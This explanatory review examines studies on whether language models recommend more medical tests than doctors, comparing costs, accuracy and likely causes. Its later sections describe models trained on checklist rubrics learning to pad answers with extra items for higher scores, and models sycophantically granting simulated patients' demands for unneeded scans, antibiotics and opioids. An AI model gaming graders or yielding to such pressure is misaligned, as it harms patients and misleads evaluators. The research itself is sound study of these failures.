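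A panel that reads only the notes would also have the same disadvantage the AI systems had, since it has not seen the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a design that avoids this problem. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. On-site physicians evaluated and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which ones the LLM had influenced. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions as a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and said they were highly satisfied with the recommendations, but the physicians' assessments and the laboratory tests were still needed to judge whether the changes were correct.

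The most convincing standard is what happens to patients, but outcomes can also be hard to interpret. ecancer's *LLM treatment advice agrees with physician recommendations in early stage HCC* describes a study of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Patients whose treatment agreed more closely with the LLMs' advice had better survival in early disease but worse survival in advanced disease. The LLMs' advice depended more on the size and number of tumours, while the doctors' decisions depended more on how well the liver was working. The LLMs' advice may have been bad for patients with advanced disease, or doctors may have departed from the standard choice for particular kinds of patient, whose chances were different to begin with.

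Assigning patients at random to AI-recommended or ordinary care would remove that doubt, but such a trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors miss a serious, treatable disease in 1% of patients and the extra tests would halve this. A sample of 200 visits would contain about two missed cases, far too few to show a difference. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Nobody can find out how the original 200 patients fared, because their notes contain nothing that would identify them.

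## Do other studies find that AI orders more than doctors?

Several other studies also find that AI orders more than doctors, and the finding predates the *NEJM AI* study. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (2024), Williams, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 emergency department notes from the University of California, San Francisco, and asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. Both models answered yes too often. But two studies from late 2026 seem to show the opposite. In one, models rejected almost every unnecessary test, and in the other, they spent less than doctors on the same patients.

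### Self-care, a visit or a test

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five LLMs with ten doctors on triage, which means deciding how much care a patient needs. For each written case, doctors and models answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Can the patient manage the problem at home?
- Does the patient need to see a clinician in person?
- Does the patient need a medical resource, such as a laboratory test, a scan or a referral?

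The cases included summaries of cancer patients, short primary care scenarios, skin disease cases, and patients' posts on a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. Three doctors read each case, and their majority answer counted as correct. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

The paper separates two kinds of error. Harm is advice that could leave a patient without care that the majority thought necessary, such as recommending self-care to someone who should see a doctor. Overburden is unnecessary care, such as a clinic visit for someone who could have stayed at home. Doctors had low rates of both on all three questions, while most of the models had higher overburden rates. On the self-care question, Qwen2.5-32B caused less overburden than several other models but much more harm on some versions of the cases. DeepSeek-R1-32B often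 did badly on both measures on the questions about visits and tests.

A model can be as accurate as a doctor and still create more work. GPT-4o agreed with the answer key 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the doctors. Suppose a doctor and a model each make ten mistakes in 100 cases. The doctor misses five patients who need care and sends five others for care they don't need, while the model sends ten patients for care they don't need. Their accuracy is the same, but the model causes twice as much unnecessary care.

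The scoring favours the doctors because their own votes made up the answer key. When three doctors split two to one, only one of them counts as wrong, so an average error rate of 9.5% means they split on more than a quarter of the questions. The models had no vote. If all doctors are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, a fourth doctor without a vote would match the majority only about 87% of the time. The scoring also favours the doctors on overburden rate, since at most one of the three can have asked for care the majority considered unnecessary. Some of the gap between doctors and models therefore comes from the scoring, although the paper doesn't show how much.

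Gourabathina and colleagues also rewrote the cases to see whether the wording mattered. Some rewrites made the patient sound more emotional or anxious, and others changed or removed the patient's gender. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the language was more colourful. To check that the rewriting had not changed the medical facts, they looked only at cases where the doctors' majority answer was the same for both versions. The table shows how much accuracy on the question about tests and referrals changed in those cases, averaged over all the rewrites.

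| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −19.5 |

Overburden often rose as well. The systems in the *NEJM AI* study read notes in a clinician's neutral prose, but worried people do not write to chatbots that way, so the measured gap might be larger for patients who describe their own symptoms. However, all five models in the triage study are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be less sensitive to tone.

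Chatbots have also ordered too many tests in simulated consultations. *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, describes a test of ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek on patients with symptoms such as wheezing or possible angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). All three chatbots were far more likely than human doctors to suggest unnecessary tests and medicines, and the article reports unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases. The chatbots also diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, so the extra tests did not come from failing to recognise the disease.

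### Tests on the Choosing Wisely lists

A study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in the same month as the *NEJM AI* paper seems to contradict it. Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the Israeli health provider Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University led the study, according to the Israeli news site Ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* (2026).

The researchers wrote 225 patient scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, the campaign against unnecessary care. The science site Hayadan's *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות* (2026) explains that the scenarios came in matched versions, one in which the patient needed no test or treatment and another with added details that justified it. One pair might describe a man with a week of ordinary back pain, who doesn't need a scan, and the same man with new weakness in both legs, who does. Using both versions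 lets the researchers detect a model that always recommends the scan as well as one that never does.

When the patient didn't need the test or treatment, six commercial models wrongly recommended it in 5.4% of responses and advised against it in the rest. When the patient did need it, they wrongly advised against it in 0.6%.

Swan reports much higher error rates on two topics. The models recommended unnecessary ECGs for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses. They recommended unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses about small thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck, often found by chance on a scan done for another reason. If each of the 15 recommendations had the same number of scenarios, these two topics would account for almost 90% of the unnecessary tests recommended, and the average error rate on the other 13 would be below 1%.

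Ariel thinks models have trouble where doctors hesitate because the models learnt medicine from what doctors write. Laban said the rate of unnecessary testing advice on identical cases ranged from below 10% to 80%, depending on the model. An average of 5.4% is therefore a poor guide to the advice a particular chatbot would give about a thyroid nodule.

The models may have done well partly because the right answers are public. Many articles repeat the Choosing Wisely recommendations, so they were almost certainly in the models' training data. A model that had only memorised the list of tests to avoid would have denied those tests to patients who needed them, so the models seem to have learnt the exceptions too. It is less clear whether they would do as well on questions that no medical society has settled.

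The study also compared its models with written recommendations, whereas the *NEJM AI* paper compared its models with what doctors order. Doctors often ignore the recommendations, as they did before many of the US veterans' cataract operations. A model could therefore follow the lists better than the average doctor and still order more tests at visits the lists don't cover.

The *Annals* researchers also did not study what happens when a patient insists on a test. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) examines this pressure in simulated emergency visits.

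### Chest pain, one test at a time

Doctors spent more than every model in only one of the studies here, *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It turned the records of 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, all at one Boston hospital, into an exercise for AI systems. Four emergency doctors who work in Hangzhou, China, did the exercise for comparison.

The model or doctor starts with the patient's history and the details recorded on arrival, then requests one test or examination at a time. Each request returns the patient's real result and adds its price to a running total that the model can see. Prices are based on Medicare's. For example, an ECG costs $15, a blood draw $45 and a detailed CT scan of the blood vessels $281. The model can take up to 20 steps and decides when to stop and name a diagnosis.

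One of the cases is a 55-year-old man with three weeks of chest pain. An ECG, a blood draw and a chest X-ray cost $93 together and don't show the cause, although one blood marker is high enough to suggest a clot. A $281 scan then finds clots throughout the lungs. All the tests in the example cost $661. Anyone who stopped after the first three tests would have saved money but might have missed a fatal disease.

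The researchers tested ten models on 400 of the visits and compared nine models with the doctors on 307 of these. They used an LLM, calibrated against a doctor's ratings, to score each diagnosis from 1 to 5. They also counted how often each participant missed a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a clot in the lungs.

| | Typical cost | Diagnostic score | Dangerous conditions missed |
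|---|---|---|---|
| Four doctors | $613 | 2.70 | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (most expensive model) | $479 | 2.69 | 39.2% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical model) | $374 | 3.04 | 23.2% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical model) | $123 | 2.68 | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (cheapest model) | $105 | 3.41 | 24.8% |

The model with the lowest testing costs was also the most accurate, so extra testing did not simply lead to better diagnoses. But even that model missed a quarter of the dangerous conditions, so its $105 figure doesn't show the right amount to spend on investigating chest pain.

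Four doctors are too few to represent the profession. Their rates of missed dangerous conditions ranged from 25.6% to 50%, almost as wide a range as the nine models', and each doctor saw different patients. They also read machine-translated cases and used an unfamiliar computer tool. The researchers excluded submissions in which a doctor ordered no examinations, which would have been among the cheapest. Wu and colleagues attribute the high spending to defensive medicine in China, where doctors tend to want more results before they decide.

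The hospital's own records offer a better comparison. Wu and colleagues priced every test recorded for a sample of 2,000 of the Boston patients, and the median total was $408. The Hangzhou doctors' typical work-up cost about half as much again. In the main test, which used written results without ECG images, nine of the ten models typically spent between $326 and $425, and the tenth spent $105. By that standard, most models ordered about as much as the American teams who treated the patients. The comparison is rough because the 400 test visits included more dangerous conditions than the whole group did.

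Even so, the models did not spend three times as much as the Boston teams, partly because of the choice of patients. Wu and colleagues included only patients who had an ECG in the emergency department and were admitted to the hospital. About 91% also had a usable result for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. In the *NEJM AI* study, much of the extra testing came at visits where the doctor had ordered no tests. The chest-pain exercise has no such visits, so a system that adds blood tests for every patient with a minor complaint would look normal in it.

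The exercise also limits what a model can gain from ordering more tests. If the Boston team never did a test, a model that orders it still pays for it but is told only that no result exists. That should lead the model to stop, but several did not. Hulu-Med-30A3 sometimes continued until the 20-step limit, and in those cases two thirds of its requests were repeats of tests that the record did not contain.

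Other models stopped too early. Troponin rises over hours, so doctors often repeat the test before ruling out a heart attack. Models that missed a heart attack had typically looked at only one of the three available troponin results. Some also treated a normal troponin as proof that the patient was safe, and never ordered the scan that would have shown a clot in the lungs or a tear in the main artery. Part of the models' saving therefore came from not ordering tests that the patient needed.

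Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions another system that improved accuracy at lower cost, so the chest-pain result is not unique.

### Does the task decide the answer?

The results may conflict because the studies gave the models different tasks. A model asked about a single test can give a complete answer by saying "no", but a request for a care plan encourages it to write a list, since a plan that says only "come back in a month if it still hurts" can look unfinished.

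| Study | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM AI* study | Write a whole care plan | 2.2 to 6.2 times the doctors' cost |
| Pursuit | Handle a simulated consultation | Unnecessary tests in over 90% of cases |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Say whether the patient needs any test, scan or referral | Most models recommended too much |
| Williams and colleagues | Say whether the patient needs admission, a scan or antibiotics | Both models recommended too much |
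| *Annals* study | Decide about one test or treatment | 5.4% unnecessary recommendations |
| Wu and colleagues | Order one test at a time and see its price | Less than the four doctors, about the same as the hospital |

The excess was clearest in the most open tasks and smallest in the *Annals* study, where each scenario involved a single decision. Two studies of preventive care fit this pattern. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked models to rank services such as screening and lifestyle advice as if the doctor had limited time. This forced the models to choose, since ranking one service higher meant ranking another lower. Their rankings were close to those of doctors, with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order, and several models were more selective than the doctors. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026)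 compared LLMs' advice with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, the federal expert panel on screening. Particular ways of asking improved agreement, and most departures from the recommendations arose because the models avoided definite statements.

However, the triage study and the San Francisco study asked yes-or-no questions and still found excess, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Both studies used older models, and Johnson and Gaissmaier found that newer ones agreed much better with official advice, so the models' age may account for part of the difference.

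The number of tests a question covers may matter more than the question's form. Suppose a model considers each test separately and recommends 5.4% of the unnecessary ones, the average in the *Annals* study. The chance that it recommends at least one unnecessary test is then 1 − 0.946ⁿ, where n is the number of unnecessary tests it considers.

| Unnecessary tests considered | Chance of recommending at least one |
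|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 11 | 46% |
| 15 | 57% |
| 28 | 79% |

The *NEJM AI* systems added tests at 45% to 79% of the visits where the doctor had ordered none. A model with the error rate from the *Annals* study would produce that range if it evaluated 11 to 28 unnecessary tests at each visit. That many could be realistic, since the NOHARM benchmark lists an average of 42 possible actions per case, though these include medicines and follow-up as well as tests. The two results could therefore both be right even if the models had the same error rate per test in both studies.

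The calculation is crude because error rates vary greatly between tests, and models tend to recommend blood tests as a set, not one by one. A doctor's mistakes would also add up in the same way, so the calculation can explain a gap between doctors and AI only if doctors consider fewer tests or reject more of them. Doctors probably do consider fewer, because they don't have time in a short visit to think about 28 tests for a sore shoulder.

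It would also explain why Gourabathina and colleagues found excess recommendations with a yes-or-no question. They asked whether the patient needed any laboratory test, scan or referral, so one mistaken suggestion among many was enough to produce a wrong yes.

Models can also miss needed tests when the task is open-ended. In the *Annals* study, models wrongly advised against necessary care in only 0.6% of responses, whereas most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. Someone writing a whole plan has to think of each test without the reminder that a scenario built around it would provide.

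A plan that must be written in one go can also look much more expensive than care given in steps, a problem the chest-pain exercise avoids. A doctor can order a cheap test today and decide about an expensive one when the result comes back. Suppose the cheap test is a $45 blood draw, and only one patient in five has a result that calls for the $281 scan. Ordering in sequence costs an average of about $101 per patient. A plan that lists both tests at the start costs $326, or 3.2 times as much, although its writer may have had the same reasoning in mind. The match with the *NEJM AI* ratio is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here.

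None of these studies tested the explanation directly, because none gave the same models the same patients in both forms. The comparisons also differ in their patients, models and standards, and any of these differences could produce a gap. Researchers could easily test the explanation by asking a model for an open plan for each of the 200 *NEJM AI* patients, then asking about each test in that plan separately in a new conversation. If the model rejected many of the tests it had just recommended, the request for a plan would be causing the excess. If it approved them again, its judgement of each test would be too generous, and narrower questions would not help much.

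## Why would a language model recommend more than a doctor?

Asking for a whole plan gives a model more chances to recommend an unneeded test, but it does not explain why the model would recommend too many tests rather than too few. There are six plausible causes, and several could apply at once. Researchers have run experiments measuring the effects of training and of pressure from patients. The evidence for the other causes is indirect, and one of them, the influence of medical writing, is conjecture.

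### Tests in place of an examination

A model that has only a written note cannot examine the patient or see them again next month, so it may recommend a test to get the missing information.

Losing the follow-up visit matters because waiting helps show which patients are sick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and 20 of them have a disease that a blood test can find. If everyone has the test today and it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, there will be 49 false alarms. If the doctor waits a month and 70% of the healthy patients recover, only 314 people still need the test, and there will be about 15 false alarms. This works only if the patients who are still tired come back. An adviser who cannot count on that has more reason to test everyone right away.

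Shahar Shelly, a neurologist and co-author of the *NEJM AI* study, favours this kind of explanation. He says in AFORAM's *Dr. AI Will See You Now* (2026) that AI is very good at identifying possibilities, but that deciding when to test also takes the patient's history, a sense of probability and clinical judgement. This is an expert's opinion, and the article includes no data to separate missing information from other causes.

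If missing information explained the whole gap, doctors given only the same text would order as much as the models. In the triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues, most models recommended more unnecessary care than doctors who read identical cases, though the scoring favoured the doctors. A better test would be to give the 200 *NEJM AI* notes, without the plans, to doctors who had never met the patients. If their plans also cost about $314 per visit, missing information could account for the entire gap. A model can also write "come back in four weeks", as a doctor can, so the lack of follow-up does not force it to recommend a test when a doctor will carry out the plan.

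### No bill and no phone calls

A model pays nothing for the tests it recommends. Suppose a patient has a 0.5% chance of a disease, and finding it would be worth $10,000. The expected benefit is $50, so an $80 test is not worth ordering under the testing rule, but an adviser who counts the cost as zero would order it.

Ignoring the price changes the decision only for some patients. If the test also does $20 of harm, the correct threshold for ordering it is a 1% chance of disease, but an adviser who counts the harm and ignores the price would use 0.2%. That adviser would wrongly recommend the test for patients whose risk is between 0.2% and 1%. These patients probably include many whose doctors ordered nothing.

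Few doctors pay for the tests they order either, and some earn fees from them, so price alone cannot explain why doctors order less. But doctors spend time on the tests they order, because they have to read each result and call patients about slightly abnormal ones. A chatbot does none of this work. *SycoEval-EM* adds that doctors face professional and legal consequences for their decisions, whereas models have no stake in what happens to the patient. Legal consequences can also push doctors to order more tests, so it is unclear whether this difference should make them order more or fewer than a model.

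A model has no budget of its own, so it takes costs into account only if its training or instructions make it do so. Telling the systems in the *NEJM AI* study to limit spending narrowed the gap with the doctors but did not close it, so neglect of cost probably explains only part of the gap.

Models might also have different values from doctors, such as giving less weight to the use of shared resources. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) found that most models fell within the range of physicians in how they weighed four values: the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice, which includes balancing one patient's good against the public's. They estimated these weights from the choices 12 models and 25 physicians made in 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options.

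The study did not measure attitudes to cost or to intervention separately, so it is only weak evidence against this explanation. It also forced a choice between two options, so it could not detect a tendency to recommend both. However, the models were far more consistent than the physicians as a group. 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas, while in 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. If a widely used model tends to recommend tests, it will probably do so for all of its users, whereas one doctor's habits affect only that doctor's patients.

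### Training that rewards complete answers

Developers first train an LLM to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the LLM to write answers that the second model scores highly. Someone comparing two care plans can easily see that one leaves out a thyroid test, but it takes medical knowledge to see that the other should not have included it.

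Developers can also train a model with a rubric, a checklist with points for each item. The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists the five qualities they cover: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, clear communication and following instructions. Completeness means including everything essential and relevant, so an accurate answer can still lose points if it leaves out a key step.

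An LLM grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points are added up:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ total points available

A model always loses points for leaving out a test that is on the checklist. It loses points for adding a test only if a physician thought to write a criterion against it, and nobody can write one against every needless test, so most unnecessary tests carry no penalty.

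Grading rubrics sometimes award points for advice that the question didn't ask for. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, describes a case about bowel cancer screening in which two criteria did this, each worth seven points. One rewarded listing other screening, such as mammograms and checks of blood pressure, hearing and vision, and the other rewarded general lifestyle advice. Four other criteria in the same rubric penalised straying from the question. A reviewer noticed the contradiction and rewrote the two criteria that rewarded additions.

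Emphasising completeness makes medical sense. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that leaving out required content is more common and more dangerous than stating something false, which fits the many severe omissions in the NOHARM benchmark. The paper also warns against scoring completeness as a simple share of items covered, citing a study in which models met many low-stakes criteria but often left out critical ones, such as telling the patient to seek emergency care.

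### How much an extra test earns

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how additions and omissions change an answer's rubric score. The researchers took a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and made one kind of change at a time. They compared scores from an ordinary rubric, which adds up the points, with scores from one that groups related criteria. In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

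| Change to the answer | Ordinary rubric | Grouped rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording alone moved the score by about a point, so the needless test and the missing advice made no clear difference under the ordinary rubric. Only naming more items clearly raised the score.

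The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with ordinary rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and its answers became four times as long. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer got the main decision right for that user. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

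This is the most direct evidence that training can reward extra recommendations. The researchers did not count the tests the trained model ordered, so it is unknown whether it ordered more. They also used only small models, and commercial developers may use other rubrics and combine them with other kinds of training.

Rubrics can miss unneeded care in answers from larger models too. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into answers written by OpenAI's o3 and scored both versions. The 13 types of error included sending a patient with a minor complaint to emergency care and adding an unsupported diagnosis. Across three medical benchmarks, the altered answer often scored the same as the original. The rubrics detected errors best when a criterion checked a specific fact, and less well when the error was an addition that nobody had anticipated.

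Longer answers generally score higher. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers told two models to give short, ordinary or detailed answers to the same clinical cases, and both models scored higher as their answers grew. Graders do not seem to reward length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared two groups of answer sheets, one with answers more than twice as long as the other's. Their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Within a single question, longer answers did better because they met more of the criteria.

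OpenAI has tried to correct for this. HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark, deducts about 0.3 points out of 100 for every 100 characters beyond 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026). A related length adjustment for HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult cases, moved KMed-31B behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters.

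Still, the length penalty does little to discourage one more test. Suppose a rubric has 50 points and naming a particular test earns five of them, or 10% of the total. A 60-character line naming the test lowers the score by less than 0.2 percentage points. If no criterion counts against the test, adding the line raises the expected score whenever the chance that the rubric lists it is more than about 2%. The patient's risk affects the score only through what the physicians put in the rubric, and the price of the test doesn't affect it at all.

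Training with rubrics does not always make answers longer, however. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's answers averaged 683 tokens (words or parts of words) before training, 425 after training with rubrics written by people, and 364 after training with the paper's own method, though a short answer can still contain a needless test. Comparing the same commercial model's care plans before and after this stage of training would provide the strongest evidence. If the earlier version ordered just as much, the rewards could not be the cause.

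### What medical writing leaves out

An LLM learns medicine largely from text, which may give a distorted picture of how doctors practise. A textbook chapter on tiredness lists dozens of possible causes and the test for each. A journal will publish a case in which tiredness turned out to be caused by a rare tumour, but not the thousands in which the patient recovered after more sleep. A model trained on such writing might associate a symptom more strongly with a list of tests than with waiting.

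Nobody appears to have tested this idea directly. It is consistent with Shelly's remark about AI's skill at identifying possibilities and with the models' restraint on the Choosing Wisely recommendations. Those recommendations are widely published, but few articles describe a doctor's decision to do nothing at an ordinary visit.

Some medical text shows doctors holding back, including the *NEJM AI* notes in which the doctor ordered no tests. Clinicians' answers also tend to be short, averaging 94 words in *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model answers. If models simply imitated practising doctors, their answers would be shorter, so the extra length probably comes from other kinds of text or from later training.

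Researchers could test the conjecture by training two otherwise identical models, one mainly on textbooks and case reports and the other mainly on complete records of ordinary visits, including visits where the doctor waited. If both models recommended the same number of tests, the choice of training text would not explain why chatbots recommend more than doctors.

### Advice that would stand up in court

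A chatbot's advice could resemble defensive medicine even though nobody can sue a chatbot for malpractice as they would a doctor. It might have learnt from doctors who practised defensively, or its developer might have trained it to avoid advice that could look negligent later. The *NEJM AI* study's lead author, Aran, warned in Stanford Health Policy's account that AI systems could bring "defensive medicine at scale".

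Aran, Shelly and Ronen Perry, of the University of Haifa's law faculty, examined the connection in a paper for *Communications Medicine*. They used medical liability cases to test whether models' advice met the legal standard of care, the care a court expects of a reasonable doctor. Legal Theory Blog's *Aran, Perry & Shelly on Legal Defensibility and Medical Procedure Escalation* (2026) gives the main results. Models varied strikingly in how defensible their advice was, particularly between generations from the same developer. More defensible advice generally involved more procedures and higher costs, but some models' advice was at least as defensible as that of others and cost less.

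A longer list of tests is easier to defend whatever the reason for its length, so the link between defensibility and cost does not show that the models were protecting anyone from a lawsuit. Liability cases usually involve patients who came to harm, often because a doctor missed something, and a longer list is more likely to include the test that would have helped. If the doctor failed to order one of 20 plausible tests, a plan with five of them chosen at random has a 25% chance of including the missing test, and a plan with ten has a 50% chance.

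Liability cases also leave out most of the patients who had similar symptoms and turned out to be well. For them, the longer plan would mostly have added expense and false alarms. A model that scored well on defensibility could therefore give the average patient poor advice. More encouragingly, some models did well with cheaper plans, which suggests that choosing the right tests can partly replace ordering more of them.

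Researchers could test more directly whether legal risk leads a model to recommend more tests by telling it that patients cannot sue the doctor and checking whether it recommends fewer. If it recommended just as many, its plans would still resemble defensive medicine, but the risk of a lawsuit would not explain them.

### Patients who insist

Models also tend to agree with the people they talk to, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. *SycoEval-EM* tested it in 1,425 simulated emergency visits. One LLM played a patient who wanted something unnecessary, and 19 others took turns as the doctor. The patient asked for one of three things:

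- a CT scan for a typical migraine with no warning signs
- antibiotics for a viral sinus infection
- opioid painkillers for a three-day-old back strain

Each "doctor" received the relevant guideline and instructions to be empathetic while following the evidence. The patient then pressed the request for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear of a brain tumour or claiming that a study supported the treatment. Three LLM judges decided whether the doctor had given in. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of two physicians who rated 95 of the conversations.

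The patient obtained the CT scan in 44.0% of visits, the antibiotics in 37.9% and the opioids in 27.2%. The results varied greatly between models.

| Model | CT scan | Antibiotics | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

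The models gave in to all five tactics at similar average rates, between 35% and 39%. Newer models did not consistently give in less often, since GPT-4.1 nano gave in 9% of the time and the later GPT-5 mini 47%. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

The researchers suggest that models resisted opioids more because the harms of opioids, such as addiction and overdose, are immediate, vivid and prominent in the models' training text. A needless scan does harm later and less visibly, through radiation, chance findings and cost. They also suggest that training on human approval makes models more likely to give in to requests. Both explanations are hypotheses. The study used only one patient story for each request, and those stories differed in more than the kind of harm. A useful check would be to repeat the migraine visits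 with a patient who had once reacted badly to the dye used in some scans, which would make the harm immediate without changing the request.

The study did not put human doctors under the same pressure, so it does not show that models give in more often than doctors do. Sycophancy also cannot explain much of the *NEJM AI* result, because those systems worked from notes, with no patient to argue with them. Sycophancy could add to the excess when patients consult a chatbot themselves. Dean Ariel, who co-led the *Annals* study of Choosing Wisely recommendations, told Ynet that models had become much better at resisting pressure when they recognise a potential danger, but that a user can still eventually persuade them. An unnecessary blood test or scan seldom looks dangerous, so a model is likely to give in when a user asks for one.

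## Can the models be made to order less?

Yes, and the simplest method is to tell them to order less. In the *NEJM AI* study, one strict instruction removed about four fifths of the excess spending. Other groups have built systems that use price data, look up guidelines or learn from thousands of practice cases. No study has yet shown that a system can order as little as a doctor does at an ordinary visit without missing patients who are ill.

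### Telling the models to save money

TechTarget describes two cost-saving prompts (written instructions given to a model with its task) from the *NEJM AI* study. One asked the systems to be cost-conscious, and the other made them extremely unwilling to spend money. Yesil gives results for a "cost-aware" prompt and a "parsimonious-but-safe" one, which are probably the same two. The table's dollar figures for these prompts are the doctors' $97 multiplied by Yesil's ratios.

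| Prompt | Ratio to the doctors' cost | Cost per visit | Excess per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cost | 3.2 | $314 | $216 |
| Cost-aware | 2.5 | about $243 | about $146 |
| Parsimonious-but-safe | 1.4 | about $136 | about $39 |

Hi-News.ru also gives 1.4 for the most restrained prompt. The mild prompt removed about a third of the excess and the strict one about 80%, so the systems can write much cheaper plans than they do by default. This doesn't show that ignoring prices causes 80% of the excess, because a system that strongly avoids spending may omit useful tests that a doctor who weighs costs properly would still order.

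The remaining gap is small enough that errors in the comparison could explain it. If the doctors' notes left out a quarter of their orders, the doctors' true average would be about $129, and the cheapest AI plans would cost only 5% more.

The published accounts report how these prompts affected cost but not care, so it is unknown whether needed tests disappeared along with needless ones. TechTarget gives no separate figure for how many of the plans made with the prompt caught an order the doctor had left out. If the share stayed near the one-fifth found without the prompt, the extra spending per catch fell from about $1,100 to about $200, and the prompt mostly removed waste. If the share fell close to zero, the systems saved money partly by dropping their most useful advice.

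The strict prompt cut $178 from the average plan, or $178,000 per 1,000 visits. If finding a disease early is worth $20,000, the invented value used earlier, that saving equals about nine early diagnoses. If the shorter plans missed more than about nine extra diagnoses per 1,000 visits, the harm would outweigh the saving, unless avoiding false alarms made up the difference.

A hospital or developer can easily add a prompt to every conversation without the user seeing it. But the two prompts had very different effects, so a hospital would have to test its own wording. A patient who asks a chatbot about a sore shoulder is unlikely to tell it to order tests sparingly.

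### A panel that sees the bill

Ordering tests one at a time, as in the chest-pain exercise, can also save money. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft, built a simulation of this process in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They used 304 cases from the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. Each case works as follows:

1. The participant, a doctor or an AI system, reads a short summary of the patient and the main complaint.
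2. The participant asks a question, orders a test or gives a final diagnosis.
3. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the participant requested. If the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, so that a missing result gives nothing away.
4. Each test adds its price to a running bill, and each doctor's visit adds $300.
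5. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and decides whether it is close enough to count as correct.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth proposes cheaper substitutes and opposes expensive tests that would reveal little. The last checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or settles on a diagnosis. In the version with a budget, the panel sees the estimated cost of an order and can cancel the order.

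The main results used o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, alone and as the model behind the panel.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

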